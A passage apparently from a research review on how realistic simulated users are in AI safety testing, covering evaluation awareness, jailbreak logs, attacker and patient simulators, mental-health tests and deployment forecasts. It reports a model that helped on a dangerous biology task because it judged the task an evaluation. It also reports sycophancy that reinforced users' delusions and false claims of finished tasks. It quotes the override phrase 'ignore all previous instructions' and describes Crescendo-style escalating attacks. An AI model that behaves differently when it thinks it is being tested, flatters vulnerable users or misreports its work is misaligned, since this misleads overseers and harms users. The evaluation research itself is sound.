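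Most of these studies concern what a model does on its own initiative, so they provide less evidence about deliberate misuse, where the user is trying to get something forbidden. A model that recognizes a test might refuse more, to pass it, or comply more, because the request seems to come from researchers. As an example of the second, Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards partly justified a helpful answer on a dangerous biology task by saying the task was an evaluation.

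### Passing for real and resembling real users

A transcript can fool a judge without fooling the target model. The judge is told that one of its two transcripts is a test and compares the whole conversation with a real one, while the target has only the conversation so far and must also respond to it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to pick out the test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

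How often a model states suspicion during an audit can be a poor guide to how well it identifies audits as a judge. GPT-5.5 rarely stated suspicion during standard audits, but as a judge it identified 99% of them. The researchers could see only some of its reasoning, so it may have been suspicious more often than they could tell. Haiku 4.5 usually mistook the test for the real transcript as a judge, but it stated suspicion during audits more than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 did.

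Measures of the target's awareness that it is being tested also give conflicting results. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used two measures of the model's internal activity and a follow-up question about whether the conversation had been real. All three separated tests from real sessions, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Audits based on real Claude Code sessions looked much like real use on one internal measure but clearly more like tests on the other internal measure and the follow-up question.

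Neither the judge's verdict nor the target's awareness of being tested shows whether the simulated user behaves as real users do. A judge model's standard for real conversation can be wrong, as with Haiku. The judge also rates one test at a time, so it can't check whether a whole set has a realistic mix of users.

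## Simulated users set beside logs of real users

A realism win rate depends on a judge model's assumptions about how people write to chatbots. Researchers can avoid this by comparing simulated users with logs of real ones. For adversarial tests, the ideal comparison would use a large set of conversations in which people tried to misuse a chatbot. The public logs contain such conversations, but they aren't labeled as misuse, and the misuse that researchers find depends on how they search for it.

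### What the logs show of misuse

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) ran the largest search, in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They pooled 2.2 million conversations, about 90% of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They scored a sample of 103,981 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, vocabulary, readability and how far the text can be compressed.

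They found hardly any difference. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. The mean over 36 comparisons was 0.016, which corresponds to a 50.8% chance of scoring higher and a 49.2% chance of scoring lower. The individual values were also small, so the low mean was not just the result of positive and negative values cancelling out. Only three were above 0.15 in either direction, and the largest was 0.20, for length.

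Creo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of real jailbreaks has an upper limit, perhaps because human ingenuity is limited, and that talk of an arms race is mistaken. But their definition of a jailbreak doesn't support this. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, as a failed one if it rated only the user's messages as toxic, and as normal otherwise.

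This rule counts a polite request for help defrauding pensioners as a normal conversation, even if the chatbot supplies a full plan. It counts a request for crude erotic fiction as a jailbreak if the chatbot writes it, and swearing at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet as an attempted jailbreak. The study therefore mostly compares rude conversations with polite ones, and it isn't surprising that these are about equally complex. The measures also don't capture the plan behind the text, so an attack that escalates slowly through simple questions would score as simple.

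*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a later study of 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, shows how much a toxicity filter can miss. It used two detectors, a list of phrases that people use to insult, threaten or coerce a chatbot (such as "ignore all previous instructions") and the moderation labels that came with the data. Only 38.6% of the messages matching the phrase list had any moderation label, partly because jailbreak phrases often contain nothing toxic. The labels mostly caught requests for toxic material.

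After correction for false matches, about 0.35% of user messages contained jailbreak phrases. These phrases were concentrated in the first message and often copied, since the 6,403 matches contained only 2,199 different texts. Pasting in a template at the start is very different from the gradual escalation that many attacker models produce. But a phrase list finds only attacks that use known phrases, and a patient, polite misuser would escape both detectors. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 that the detectors should have caught. The logs are therefore evidence that some real misuse is crude and copied, but they don't show what share of misuse this represents.

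### Comparing whole sets of conversations

Ordinary use is much easier to study than misuse because the logs contain so much of it. Liu and colleagues built realsim, a framework that compares a set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones. They selected about 1,000 real dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The dialogues covered 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. A language model summarised each task in fewer than 20 words, and seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot.

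Three ordinary models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, provided six of the seven simulators. Each model was instructed to play either "a human user" or a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh simulator was UserLM, a model trained to write users' messages.

The researchers compared eight features: what the user wants from each message, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal information, knowledge of the subject, length, style and language errors. For most features that fall into categories, they used the total variation distance,

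TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the real and simulated sets. The shares below are invented.

| Feedback in the user's message | Real users | Simulated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Positive | 5% | 40% | 35 |
| Negative | 8% | 4% | 4 |
| Other | 7% | 6% | 1 |

The differences add up to 70, which the formula halves to 35 because each message missing from one category is an extra message in another and so is counted twice. To match the real mix, 35 of every 100 simulated messages would have to change category.

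Word counts need a different measure, such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for 151 words being closer to 150 than 2,000 is. For two sets of equal size, it is the average difference in length when the shortest conversation in one set is paired with the shortest in the other, the second shortest with the second shortest, and so on. If three real conversations have 50, 100 and 300 words and three simulated ones have 100, 150 and 200, both sets average 150 words, but the differences are 50, 50 and 100, so the distance is about 67 words. Similarly, GPT-4o mini playing "a human user" averaged 7.01 turns, the same as the real users, but the distance between the two sets was 0.91 turns.

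The last two columns of this table give total variation distances from the real users.

| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Feedback distance | Personal information distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, persona | 524 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
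| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

GPT-5.2 with a persona wrote about 300 words per message, while real users wrote about 21. Five of the seven simulators made fewer language errors than real users. Simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more, express more joy, and say more about their relationships, their past and their plans. Their requests differed too, with real job applicants mostly asking the chatbot to write or edit something and GPT-4o mini asking how to improve a résumé.

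Personas made all three models less realistic in how much they disclosed, presumably because a model given a life story keeps mentioning it. Testers who add personas to an attacker model for variety may be making its disclosures less realistic in the same way.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, so tests that rely on them may overstate how well chatbots perform. One weakness of the comparison is that the real users were talking to different, mostly older models and may have given less praise because they got worse answers. Liu and colleagues also prevented every simulator from stopping before the fourth turn and ended all conversations after the tenth. Neither the older models nor the turn limits could explain a fourteenfold difference in word count.

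### A model trained to write the user's side

Models probably imitate users poorly because they are trained to be good assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages instead. They had GPT-4o summarise the user's general goal in each of 343,951 WildChat conversations. Starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had no assistant training, they trained it to predict each user message from that goal and the conversation so far. They also trained it to output an end-of-conversation marker after the chatbot's last reply.

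They tested how well UserLM predicts what people write by measuring its perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens (words or parts of words) in a text the probabilities P₁ to P_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln Pᵢ)

A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of real conversations, UserLM's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model the researchers had not trained themselves.

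UserLM was also better at staying in the user's role. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM. In another test, when the chatbot suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its original goal 71% of the time and UserLM 95%.

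Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve coding and maths problems with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the score with real users. UserLM revealed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from UserLM describing the problems badly rather than from GPT-4o coping badly with real people.

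### People and simulators with the same chatbot

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did include people in its version of τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, who are usually simulated. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and 31 models played the same customers with the same agent. Differences between the human and simulated customers therefore can't come from the agent, as they could in realsim.

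The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six things and took the average. Four of the scores concern behaviour: style, sharing of information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth measures whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people, and the sixth whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

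2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Other gaps were wider by this score, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer, which was 1% for GPT-4o and 29% for people.

The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers but a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. This is good evidence that simulated customers can make an agent look better than it is.

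More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, so testers can't assume that a newer model will be more realistic. Scores rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not consistently in other model families. Even among the GPT models, the gain could be tiny. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1 and GPT-5 scored 72.4.

Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back, but this didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, while the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

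UserLM, the closest to real users on most of realsim's measures, scored only 62.0 here, probably because the two studies test different things. Some of realsim's dialogues come from WildChat, on which UserLM was trained. In τ-bench, a simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions and supply the right names and order numbers, and UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that is realistic in one setting may be unrealistic in another, so a high score in either study is weak evidence of how a model would play a misuser.

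The human customers were paid to play a role, and a judge model removed conversations in which they seemed to play it badly. In a check, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had found acceptable. The human conversations used for comparison may therefore lack some of the carelessness that distinguishes people from models.

### Agreement with human ratings

A simulator that writes unlike a person might still lead to the right judgement of a chatbot. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine chatbots on maths problems or documents. After each conversation, the person rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks and also rated the chatbots in those simulated conversations.

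The researchers grouped the results by model and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups per task, and compared the two sets of ratings. When the simulated users had basic instructions to reason before writing each message, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Detailed user profiles, which could include what the person knew, how they wrote and how they gave feedback, raised it to 0.77 and 0.70.

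These profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. The higher correlations therefore show how well a simulator can do with information about each user that a developer testing a new product doesn't have. Dou and colleagues also tried several kinds of profile and reported the best for each task, which slightly inflates the result.

How closely a simulator resembled real users was only loosely connected to how well it agreed with human ratings. For documents, people wrote an average of 33 words per message. Setting a target length brought the simulator down to 31 words but only slightly improved its agreement with the ratings, while the simulator that agreed best wrote 58. This supports checking resemblance and agreement separately.

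Human ratings are noisy. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same chatbot, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 42% of cases. A simulator's ratings can match the human average, but there is often no single human rating of an individual conversation to match.

### From cooperative users to adversarial ones

None of these studies gave the simulated user a harmful goal, and realsim took its WildChat dialogues from the part of the collection without toxicity flags, so their results may not hold for adversarial users. Their methods would still work. A researcher could give an attacker model the goals of real misusers and compare its conversations with theirs feature by feature.

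The findings about style probably apply to attacker models too, since most are ordinary assistants with different instructions and are likely to write long, tidy messages as well. GPT-4o's tendency to answer its own questions also closely resembles the behavior of Huang and colleagues' trained attackers, which began to talk like assistants after about two turns.

Simulated users are easy to please, which makes chatbots look better than they are, but this finding almost certainly doesn't apply to simulated attackers. Many attacker models are instructed to continue until a judge model rates the attack a success. In the arithmetic example, a real student might object once to 408 and then accept it, while the attacker model keeps repeating 398. Real misusers may also give up after a refusal or settle for useless instructions. Persistent attacker models may therefore make chatbots look worse than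 they are.

Disclosure could have the opposite effect, because an attacker model that explains itself as fully as a simulated customer does may reveal a purpose that a real misuser would hide, making the target model refuse more often. Which of these errors is larger presumably depends on the attacker and the target. We can also only presume that the finding on capability applies here. A stronger attacker model may well find more failures, but that doesn't make it more like the people who misuse chatbots.

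The studies of cooperative users are a better guide to simulated users who intend no harm but whose conversations gradually become harmful, since the real people they represent also come to a chatbot for help. But someone in distress still has little in common with a customer returning an air purifier.

### What unrealistic harmless users do to a detector

Developers also use simulated conversations to test misuse detectors, which requires simulating harmless users as well as attackers. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of harmless users can affect the results. The paper's detector calculates how the target model's parameters would change if it were trained to answer "Sure", and compares that change with the pattern for known harmful requests. The main version scores up to three user messages at a time and uses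 the highest of these scores for the whole conversation.

The researchers compared the 537 human-written attacks in the MHJ dataset first with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about cooking, travel and similar topics, and then with 2,000 conversations from WildChat. A random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation 98% of the time with the synthetic set and 76% of the time with WildChat. A threshold chosen on the synthetic set wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the WildChat ones.

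On a service with 10,000 conversations a day, 10 of them attacks, the old threshold would flag about 9,080 harmless conversations. If the developer reset the threshold to flag only 10% of harmless traffic, false alarms would fall to 999, and the detector would catch about 4 of the 10 attacks.

The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly two turns, but length can't be the main reason the detector flagged so many WildChat conversations. A detector that takes the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation, but 740 of the 2,000 WildChat conversations had only two or three user turns. Even if the detector flagged every longer one, it must also have flagged at least 75% of these 740 to reach 90.9% overall. Sheta and colleagues deliberately left in a few conversations with jailbreak templates, because real traffic contains them, so some of the alarms were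 arguably correct.

The choice of attacker mattered as much. When the researchers replaced the human attacks with 149 successful ones by Crescendo, the automated method that escalates gradually, the 76% fell to 31%. The detector rated these attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations, apparently because their messages were neutral and formal. A developer therefore needs to test with both realistic harmless users and realistic misusers, and public logs supply many more of the harmless ones.

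### What logs cannot supply

A log records what people typed but not why. The same question about poisons can come from a novelist, a worried parent, a safety researcher or a poisoner. Creo and colleagues defined jailbreaks by their outcome because intent is hard to measure. Surrounding messages sometimes reveal intent, and logs from people harmed by a chatbot may come with a known history, but most records contain only the text of an unknown person.

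Severe misuse is also so rare that a log of a million conversations, such as WildChat, may contain no examples of it. WildChat can still help predict common faults, which appear in it many times.

The users of most concern have good reasons to stay out of the logs. WildChat's users agreed to have their chats published, which someone planning a crime would be very unlikely to do. That person could use a private service or run an open model at home. A developer can search its own private logs, but a report based on them covers only the misuse that its monitoring has caught.

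Even among people who accept being recorded, the rate of misuse varies by model. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M study, the share of conversations with user messages labelled as harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for a small open model. Most of this variation was present in the users' first messages, before the models had replied, so the models seem to have attracted different people or different requests. Logs of misuse from one chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how people misuse another.

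Finally, the logs are old. Neither LMSYS-Chat-1M nor the larger WildChat release contains a conversation with any model released in 2026. People adapt to the chatbot they are using, and many of the refusals that users tried to get around in these logs are ones that current models would word differently or not give.

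## Simulated people in crisis: clinicians' ratings and real transcripts

Simulated people in a mental health crisis are easier to check against reality than simulated misusers. People in crisis aren't trying to defeat the chatbot, so a tester doesn't have to guess at a hidden strategy. Some of them, or their families, have later given researchers their chat logs. Clinicians who have treated such people can also judge whether a simulated one is believable. The main difficulty is that the harm may build up over weeks, while most tests simulate a single conversation.

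### How VERA-MH works

The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

The test uses 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30 would be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The developers assigned other traits randomly and independently, including age, isolation, access to care and how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts. Language models wrote biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the results. Assigning traits independently covers many combinations, but these traits tend to go together in real life, so the personas don't form a realistic population.

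A language model then plays each persona in conversation with the chatbot. The developers recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each. Every conversation starts with no memory of the others.

Next, a judge model answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, under five headings. The headings cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. Under each heading, the questions run from the most to the least serious fault, and the first fault the judge finds determines whether the rating is "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". The chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault. For each heading, the final report gives the share of conversations with each rating, excluding those where the heading wasn't relevant.

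### Whether clinicians and the judge agree

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version that had only ten personas. Three language models each played all ten personas with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of at most 20 turns. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation under the five headings.

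The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

Three clinicians each rated 90 conversations under five headings. Comparing every two clinicians gives 1,350 pairs of ratings, and they disagreed in 229 of them. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed in about 975. Alpha is therefore 1 − 229/975, or 0.77. Between the judge model and the clinicians' majority rating, alpha was 0.81, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge is better than a clinician, because a majority rating is less erratic than an individual one.

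In 63 of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", which can easily happen when a single fault decides the rating. The four judge models the researchers tried missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated as high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rating form, so outside clinicians might agree less. The researchers also work for the company and hold shares in it.

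### Whether the simulated users are believable

The clinicians also rated the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for how believable the users were as people with mental health problems, but 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians thought repetition was the least realistic feature, and the developers have since tried to reduce it.

The simulated users didn't always behave as intended. About suicide risk, 71.6% of the clinicians' ratings matched the persona's assigned level, and most of the rest were too low. Only 36.5% matched for disclosure, meaning how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts.

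That is about what chance would produce. The clinicians rated disclosure as low in 27% of cases, moderate in 45% and high in 27%. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match the intended level between 27% and 45% of the time, whatever mix of levels the developers had intended. Most mismatches were by one level, which is also unsurprising when there are only three levels.

Guarded users are the hardest test because the chatbot has to recognise the risk from hints. If a persona meant to be guarded talks openly, the test is easier than the developer thinks.

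The alpha of 0.81 is good evidence that VERA-MH can score a conversation as these clinicians would, but it is no evidence that people in crisis talk to chatbots the way the simulated users do. Alpha measures whether raters agree about a transcript, and they can agree perfectly about one that no real person would have produced. In this study, the judge agreed with the clinicians about equally well on more and less realistic conversations.

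Even the realism ratings are hard to interpret, because it is unclear what standard the clinicians should have used. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots. The developers also lacked a clear standard when they made the simulated users more realistic. Early versions wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the simulated users to leave if they felt they would get nothing more of value, and many left in apparent frustration. This seems more natural, but nobody has checked how often real users leave this way.

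Newer simulators get higher ratings but have the same limitation. Li, Narang and colleagues (*SimAI*, 2026) built a simulated patient based on a map of how the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed it for 15 minutes and rated its authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average. The researchers caution that the ratings don't show that the map matches what drives real patients, and that any safety test using the simulator depends on its validity.

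#### Simulated patients beside human ones

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated depressed patients with human conversations, using two simulation methods and seven language models. The people averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319.

The simulated patients also moved past their problems faster than the real people did. A model classified each message by whether the patient was stuck in a problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a change. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were still stuck, while the simulated patients had mostly moved on by about turn 3. The simulated patients also became positive quickly, whereas the people often sent neutral messages or filler. A chatbot tested on such patients would rarely face someone who makes no progress for an hour.

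The human conversations were acted or crowd-sourced, and the other party was a counsellor or supporter rather than a chatbot, so the study doesn't compare simulated patients with real people in crisis. It does suggest that clinicians' judgements of realism have some value. When 20 professionals compared pairs of simulated patients, the majority preferred the one closer to the human data in 92% of pairs, although the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

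### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real cases. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel. One person died by suicide.

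The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model then applied the codes to the whole collection. It labeled 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 80% of chatbot messages as showing at least one marker of sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is more than 70% in a chart that seems to give each person equal weight.

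"Sycophancy" is a broad category here. It includes summarising what the user has just said, which 36.3% of chatbot messages did and which a good listener might also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

These percentages describe 19 unusual cases. Many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the news, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm, and the researchers had few of the participants' diagnoses. The logs therefore can't show how common such episodes are or whether the chatbot caused them.

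The model's annotations matched the majority of human annotators on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages, and accuracy varied a lot between codes. For suicidal thoughts, two researchers read all 81 messages that the model had flagged and confirmed 69. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages that the model had missed, such as those containing euphemisms.

### How the simulations differ from the logs

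No study has directly compared VERA-MH's simulated users with these 19 people, so the comparison below draws on separate studies. It is rough because VERA-MH is about suicide risk and the logs are mainly about delusions.

| | VERA-MH validation | Logs of reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 personas | 19 people |
| Conversations | 90 | 4,761 |
| Length of a conversation | At most 20 turns | Median 14 messages, mean about 82 |
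| Earlier conversations | None | About 250 per person on average |

The typical real conversation was short enough that twenty turns, or about 40 messages, would cover most of it, though the high mean shows that some were far longer. The simulation leaves out each person's chat history, which averaged more than 20,000 messages. Some people pasted text from one conversation into the next to preserve the chatbot's personality, which a test without memory can't reproduce.

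The developer also chooses the level of risk that a simulated user starts with. In the logs, the problem could develop during the conversation. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a conscious version of a character. A test that starts with a delusional user can measure whether a chatbot reinforces the delusion, but not whether it would have helped to create it.

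Many of VERA-MH's simulated users left in frustration, while all 19 real people expressed a bond with the chatbot. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk longer may also have become more affectionate. Either way, a simulated user who only wants useful answers represents these people poorly.

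Suicidal statements were rare in the logs, with 69 confirmed among more than 200,000 user messages. VERA-MH is designed to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk, so most of its conversations should contain some sign of it. This is sensible in a test, but a chatbot that recognises a crisis in a short conversation mostly about that crisis may still miss a single suicidal remark in a long history of affectionate messages and invented physics.

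#### Replaying the real transcripts

In *DelusionEval*, some of the same researchers (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation history more directly. They took 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from 18 people's logs. They showed newer models each excerpt up to a given user message and had them write the next reply. They left these replies out of the conversation, which continued as it had in the original.

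In a separate experiment, the researchers included more of the original history before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers had to leave excerpts from near the start of a conversation out of the longer condition, so the two rates may be based on slightly different sets of messages. Still, this is the best evidence here that a short simulation can make a chatbot look safer than it would be with a real user's history.

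Replay has its own weaknesses. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, which creates the same problem as selecting scripts that worked once. Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies when the researchers ran it again, and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's rate was therefore about 71 points lower than in the original replies, but only 35 points lower than in the rerun. The 71-point gap may also include the effects of the original product's memory and hidden instructions, which the replay lacked.

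Like any fixed script, a replay also can't show how the person would have responded to a better reply.

#### Longer simulations

Several groups have tried to simulate crises over a longer period. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a fixed script of 30 messages, one for each day, in which a stressed and isolated man gradually becomes psychotic. A clinical psychologist checked the script. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) placed a crisis after 30 simulated sessions and tested what the chatbot did later, including when the user never mentioned the crisis again. The researchers chose the probability of each course the simulated user could follow, and they warn against reading these probabilities as estimates of how often real people follow each one.

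Longer conversations can also expose new faults in the simulation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 20-turn conversations. In one, a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, reported being in an ambulance and then arrived at the hospital, apparently without pausing the chat. The chatbot replied as though this were normal. The researchers acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated their simulated user on real conversations.

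### An audit of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing tests with real use. The researchers, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, ran four published safety tests on the company's mental health chatbot, Ash, and audited 20,000 of its real conversations. On two of the tests, including one with multi-turn attacks, Ash and the other current models scored close to 100%, so these tests could no longer distinguish between them.

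Real users often expressed risk indirectly. One used a private code of symbols and colours for suicidal thoughts. Ash's separate safety classifier missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A test writer would be unlikely to invent such a case.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random and found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1.0%. Ash provided crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but with only six cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 46% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A judge model flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, so almost half of its alarms were false even though it was right about more than 99% of the harmless conversations. A test like VERA-MH, in which 90% of users are at some risk, would hardly reveal this high share of false alarms.

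The audit still doesn't validate the tests. The researchers tested Ash's model without the product's other safeguards, which real users had. The audit also included only users who had agreed to share their data.

No published study seems to directly compare simulated people in crisis with real people in crisis talking to chatbots. Researchers with suitable logs and the participants' consent could start by cutting off a real conversation at some point, having a simulated user write the next message from the same history, and comparing it with what the person wrote. Repeating this at many points would show whether simulated users disclose too much, recover too soon or lose interest in the chatbot when real people stay attached to it.

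## Forecasts checked against what happened after release

A developer can also cut off real conversations and have a new model write the chatbot's replies. OpenAI does this before it releases a model, uses the replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave, and compares the forecast with what happens after release. This comparison is a very direct test of predictive validity.

Williams and colleagues describe the method, called deployment simulation, in five steps:

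1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the judge model's instructions for each known misbehaviour and calculate the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
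5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the two shares.

In the arithmetic example, a real user might have objected three times to 408. The researchers would keep the conversation up to the third objection, including the old model's replies, and check whether the new model agrees with 398. If the judge flagged 12 of 100,000 sampled replies for accepting a wrong answer, the forecast would be 12 per 100,000.

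The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts are for the last three models and cover 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful reply, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

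The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### Compared with selected prompts

OpenAI usually anticipates harmful replies with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations selected because earlier models answered them badly. These prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours, so over three releases they give 27 predictions of whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

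Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, all for extremism. No model gave a bad reply to the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Counting these ties as misses is fair, because a test that always gives zero is useless for prediction, but the prompts predicted the wrong direction only three times. For the 14 smaller changes, the prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times, so neither was much better than guessing.

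Selected prompts can mislead because they contain only hard cases. On the prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of bad replies rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1. In real use, the share fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, presumably because the new model did better with more ordinary requests. Selecting prompts on which older models failed also makes new models look better than they are. Sometimes the judge marks acceptable replies as bad. The worse score on the hate prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, came from requests to translate hateful text, which the rules allow.

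To forecast exact rates from the prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour,

log q = α log x + β

where x is the share of bad replies to the prompts and q is the real rate. Each line has two adjustable numbers and rests on only three earlier models, so it is easily thrown off. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no bad replies to the prompts, and the line forecast 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

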